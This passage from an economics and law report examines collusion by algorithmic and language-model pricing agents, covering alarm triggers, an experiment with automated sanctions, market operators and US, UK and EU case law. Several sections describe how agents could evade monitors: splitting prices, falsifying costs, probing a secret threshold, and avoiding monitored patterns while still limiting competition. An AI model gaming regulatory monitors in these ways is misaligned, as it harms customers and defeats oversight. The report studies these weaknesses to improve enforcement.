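Whether evasion matters depends on what the trigger measures. If it detects nearly identical prices, two sellers could avoid it by charging 1.90 and 1.95 instead of 1.925 each. Their average profit would fall by less than 0.2%, and they could take turns being the cheaper seller. Agents could similarly avoid a trigger for simultaneous price rises by raising prices on different days.

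An alarm based on the price level is harder to exploit. To stay below it for long, agents would have to charge close to the estimated competitive price, which is what the regulator wants, or inflate the estimate, for example by reporting false costs. A generous threshold can still allow much higher prices. Under New York's conduct test for electricity bids, a plant with a reference of $40 can bid $139 without failing.

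The closest experiment to an automatic halt is *Institutional AI*. Two firms run by language models each chose how much of two products to make. Software checked for simultaneous changes in output, unusually similar output, high market concentration and firms that specialised in one product. If these signals persisted, the software first warned the firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspended it from the market. Firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing.

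The researchers ran 90 simulations without rules, 90 with a ban in the prompt and 90 with automatic enforcement. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules, 44% with the ban and 5.6% with enforcement. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the signals hadn't persisted long enough. Most of the effect therefore probably came from warnings and fines rather than halts.

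It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was real. The researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation, two of the signals the software monitored. The agents' prompts also told them what the software was monitoring and advised them to diversify. The agents may have learned to avoid the monitored patterns while still limiting competition in other ways. Total profit fell by only 16%, and fines may account for part of that. The researchers also warn that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

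A simple price freeze would be a weak threat under the paper's deterrence rule, which requires the probability of a sanction multiplied by its cost to be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. In the two-seller market, that extra profit is 0.1146 per period. If the chance of a sanction is 10%, the sanction has to cost a seller at least 1.15, or about 3.4 periods of monopoly profit. Freezing both prices at 1.925 costs the sellers nothing, so it won't deter them however accurate the alarm is.

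Researchers disagree about whether to publish the triggers. *Institutional AI* makes its rules public so that agents know what to avoid and auditors can check every decision. Reid and colleagues say that triggers protecting shared resources, such as a common pool of computing credits, must stay hidden so that agents can't game them. The same reasoning could apply to pricing triggers, though they don't say so.

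Keeping the trigger secret would probably help only temporarily, because agents can learn something about it from every halt. If the trigger were a simple price limit between 1.473 and 1.925, an agent could locate it to within 0.01 in about six tests by trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time. A trigger based on a noisy running sum would take longer to work out, but an agent that reprices every ten minutes has many chances to learn.

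## Who can run these tests and halts, and what may follow an alarm?

A competition authority, a marketplace, a seller and the supplier of a pricing model could each run some of these tests and halts. None of them normally holds all the data, and those with the best data often have little reason to look for coordination.

| Operator | Data it normally holds | What it could run | Main reason not to |
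|---|---|---|---|
| Competition authority | Posted prices; sales, costs, logs and perhaps frozen policies after a formal demand | Screens and break tests from outside; conduct tests and regret audits once it has records | False alarms use up staff, and few correct ones lead to a case |
| Marketplace | Every price change and sale on its site, but seldom sellers' costs or logs | Lead-lag tests, probes, random publication delays, halts | Sellers may leave, and high prices may not hurt its income |
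| Seller | Its own prices, sales, costs, logs and frozen policy | Regret audits, repeated prompts, tests in simulated markets | A bad result costs profit and creates evidence |
| Model supplier | Prompts, outputs and model versions, but sales and costs only if customers supply them | Tests of new versions in simulated markets; comparisons across customers | Customers pay for profit, and comparing rivals means handling their secrets |

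The authority is the only one of the four whose job is to protect customers. It also has the least information at the start.

A seller can audit its own agent thoroughly, and an audit that finds no coordination might help it in court. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* points out that American price-fixing cases can expose a firm to treble damages. But a seller that finds its agent coordinating must either stop it and give up the extra profit, or let it continue and hold a record showing that it knew.

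A model supplier could see patterns that no single seller can, such as two rivals' agents responding to each other. To do so, it would have to combine competitors' confidential records, which plaintiffs accuse shared pricing services of doing. It would need to keep those records away from the software that recommends prices.

### Would a marketplace want lower prices?

A marketplace's incentive to act against coordination depends on how it charges. In the two-seller market, sellers' combined revenue is 1.389 per period at the competitive price and 1.405 at the monopoly price. If the sellers coordinated, a marketplace that takes a percentage of revenue would earn about 1% more, while one that charges a fixed fee per sale would earn 23% less. These figures ignore customers who stop using the site, which is probably a marketplace's best reason to care about coordination.

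A marketplace can also act without an alarm, by showing the products of sellers who cut their prices to more buyers. In a theoretical model by the economists Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest, such rules can help customers even when sellers collude, and the marketplace needs little information to apply them. In their simulations with Q-learning agents, getting these benefits could require a rule that depended on past prices and favoured some sellers over others. Such rules made it harder for the agents to take turns winning customers.

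A simple example in the two-seller market shows why steering buyers is powerful and why it can fail. Suppose the marketplace shows buyers only the cheaper product, and picks one at random when prices are equal. Two sellers charging 1.925 would then earn 0.266 each on average. A seller that cut its price by a penny would double its profit to about 0.53. Without steering, the best undercut raises profit by only 22%.

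Competition under this rule would push prices down towards cost. At cost, consumer surplus would be about 1.00 per period, compared with 0.715 under ordinary competition. But the threat of a price war could also deter sellers from undercutting. If the war would be permanent, they could sustain a price of 1.925 at any discount factor above about 0.52. Customers would then have one product at that price instead of two, and their surplus would fall from 0.327 to 0.214.

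### Why a correct alarm may not reveal an offence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, requires an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), an algorithmic pricing case, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explained that plaintiffs must show something like a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Plaintiffs may rely on circumstantial evidence, but parallel prices alone are not enough, because each firm may have chosen its price independently.

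Plaintiffs therefore also need what lawyers call plus factors. The Third Circuit lists three main kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. A regret audit could provide evidence of the second, because an agent that keeps charging 1.925 when it could earn 22% more at 1.662 seems to be acting against its own interests.

But the court also recognises that in a market with few sellers, the first two factors may show only that each firm expects its rivals to match a price cut. If a price cut forced by a probe sets off a price war, economists such as Calvano and colleagues see evidence of collusion, but a lawyer for the seller could present the same result as a lawful reason not to cut the price.

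European Union law has a similar gap. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", which include some coordination short of an agreement. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, quotes the EU's position that producers may change their prices while taking account of competitors' present or foreseeable conduct. This appears to permit what an agent does when it only watches posted prices.

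The agreement requirement further reduces the number of useful alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 markets, a screen raised 65 alarms, of which 16 were correct. If a quarter of those 16 markets involved an agreement, only four of the 65 alarms would point to an offence.

### Two rulings on the same hotel software

American appeals courts have considered the use of Cendyn's software in two cities. Judge Bea (2025) wrote the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The plaintiffs alleged that competing hotels had licensed the same software and that prices then rose. They did not allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to recommend another's prices, and they had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves. The court held that the individual licences did not restrain competition between the hotels. The Supreme Court declined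 to review the case in April 2026.

In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar lawsuit against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals ruling to let algorithmic price-fixing claims survive a motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs alleged that:

- the hotels continuously gave the software confidential prices and occupancy figures, which it used to recommend prices to all of them;
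- each hotel knew that its competitors were doing the same;
- the hotels accepted about 90% of the recommendations, and the supplier discouraged them from overriding the rest;
- they kept room rates high as occupancy fell, although empty rooms also meant fewer gamblers in their casinos.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The alleged pooling of confidential data and the claim of an agreement between hotels distinguished the cases, although both complaints cited the 90% acceptance rate. The Third Circuit also decided only that the allegations were plausible. It drew no conclusion about how the software works, and the plaintiffs still have to prove their case.

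Sellers using independent pricing agents are harder to hold liable than either group of hotels. Two sellers that separately buy access to the same language model, and give it only public prices and their own data, resemble the hotels in *Gibson*. A plaintiff whose only evidence was high prices and a convincing residual correlation would probably lose in both courts.

### What the RealPage settlement changes

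RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, settled with the US Justice Department without admitting liability. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May, and a later Justice Department filing refers to the judgment as entered.

The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the main terms:

- **Recommendations.** With limited exceptions, the software may not use nonpublic data from competing owners when it recommends a rent.
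- **Training.** Competitors' nonpublic data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. Models trained on it may not identify geographic effects any finer than a state.
- **Overrides.** RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation.
- **Price limits.** If the software limits how much a recommended rent can change from one day to the next, the limits must be the same in both directions, and the landlord chooses the percentage.

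The last term is the closest the settlement comes to a circuit breaker. It removes a bias towards increases but does not cap rents, which could still rise steadily within the limit. The settlement also leaves public data available, and the judgment applies only to RealPage, so an independent agent that reads rivals' advertised prices would face none of these restrictions.

The US Department of Justice's wider theory also depends on a shared supplier, which sellers with separate agents don't have. In a related case against the landlord Willow Bridge, the department alleged in July 2026 that landlords had agreed with RealPage to align their pricing. It alleged that they did so by licensing RealPage's products and sharing confidential data, with an understanding of the likely effect.

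### State laws, Britain and the European Union

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes suing easier, because plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The definition might include a language model that several sellers use, but using the same model would not by itself establish a conspiracy.

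New York's law, in force since December 2025, is narrower in subject. It targets software that collects rental data from several residential landlords, analyses it and recommends rents. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. Even if the law survives in full, it would not apply to separate agents selling groceries or petrol.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has the most direct means of acting on tacit coordination among independent agents. Britain's ban on anticompetitive agreements does not cover such coordination, but the CMA can open a market investigation without evidence of wrongdoing and impose remedies, including ordering a company to sell part of its business. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the CMA recognises that predictable algorithms may encourage tacit coordination and that more advanced systems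 may learn it on their own. It has also warned that agents working for rival firms could weaken competition between those firms.

The European Commission has made algorithmic pricing an enforcement priority, and one of its officials said in July 2025 that several cartel investigations involved the practice. The known European cases mostly concern shared systems or agreements between people. In one of these, *Eturas*, an online booking system capped the discounts Lithuanian travel agents could offer. The EU's top court held that agents who knew about the cap could be liable without an explicit agreement. That ruling would be hard to apply to rivals who never received a common message.

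| Law or decision | Shared pricing software | Independent agents using public prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Covered if there is evidence of an agreement | Not covered on parallel prices alone |
| RealPage settlement | Restricts RealPage's products | Not covered |
| California's AB 325 | Covered if part of a conspiracy or used with coercion | Separately built agents fall outside the definition |
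| New York's rent-software law | Covers residential rents | Not covered |
| EU Article 101 | Covered if there is an agreement or concerted practice | Tacit coordination alone is lawful |
| UK market investigation | Covered, without proof of wrongdoing | Covered, without proof of wrongdoing |

### Can anyone demand a policy or order a halt?

The RealPage judgment gives the US Department of Justice and a court-appointed monitor unusually good access to a pricing system. They can inspect the company's code, plain-language descriptions of its algorithms, and documents showing how its models are trained and set prices. The monitor serves for three years, with a possible extension of up to 18 months. But RealPage agreed to this access, so the judgment sets no general rule for other sellers.

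In an ordinary American investigation, the department can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a firm to hand over documents and answer questions. Such a demand could produce logs and perhaps a stored Q-learning table. It is less clear that it would let investigators test a frozen policy on thousands of invented situations, or require a supplier to keep an old language model running for them.

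No authority appears to have ordered independent pricing agents to randomise their prices or halted them for coordinating. The CMA's powers after a market investigation look like the most promising basis for such an order, but a full investigation is far too slow to act as a circuit breaker. Legislatures can impose simpler rules in advance, as Austria and Western Australia have done with their fuel-pricing laws.

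A marketplace could act faster by writing delays and halts into its contracts with sellers. But if it replaced rival sellers' prices with its own estimate of the competitive price during a halt, it would be setting prices for competitors, even though it meant to lower them. Steering and random publication delays are safer in this respect because each seller still chooses its own price.

### Should algorithmic coordination count as agreement?

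The legal dispute over tacit coordination is older than pricing software. Richard Posner argued that a price rise in a concentrated market can be an offer, which rivals accept by matching it. Donald Turner, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that courts had no workable remedy for such pricing because they could not order firms to ignore their rivals or set prices themselves.

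Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that software removes both this obstacle and the problem of proof. A court can examine or test an algorithm in ways it cannot with an executive's mind. It can also forbid a harmful design without setting prices or banning pricing software. Sethi would therefore treat the choice of a collusive algorithm as the extra element that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful tacit agreement.

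The proposed test depends on the kind of software. Experts would inspect simple programs for rules that tie prices to rivals' conduct. They would put learning agents in a simulated market and look for reward and punishment. For shared software, they would apply Harrington's test of whether adopters' prices rise with the number of adopters.

The test for learning agents is the weakest of the three. Memoryless agents can reach high prices without punishing rivals, so they would pass. Calvano and colleagues' agents lost most of their extra profit when paired with unfamiliar rivals, so an agent that coordinates with its actual rival might look competitive in a court's simulation. The remedy is also uncertain, because a harmless-looking sentence in a prompt can raise prices, and a judge would struggle to say in advance which sentences to forbid.

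Chen objects to the collusion framework itself because it treats software as though it had human intentions. Algorithms can harm customers in ways that barely resemble collusion, so Chen would regulate their structure: how firmly they commit a seller to a strategy, what data they use, and whether an outside company supplies them. The example of a fast seller and a slow one supports this view, because both charge more than the competitive price without coordinating. Under structural rules, regulators would also not need to prove coordination, but the rules would restrict many sellers who compete normally.

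Gardner and Londoño (2026) oppose new legislation in *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argue that existing law can handle shared confidential data, and that experiments produce collusion only under narrow conditions, such as few sellers and no new entrants. They would rather remove barriers to entry, citing simulations in which the random arrival of competitors disrupted coordination the most. Their arguments are a fair warning against applying simulation results to every market, but they do not account for the evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose in real markets with few sellers. In such markets, existing law offers customers little protection against independent agents while they wait for a new competitor.
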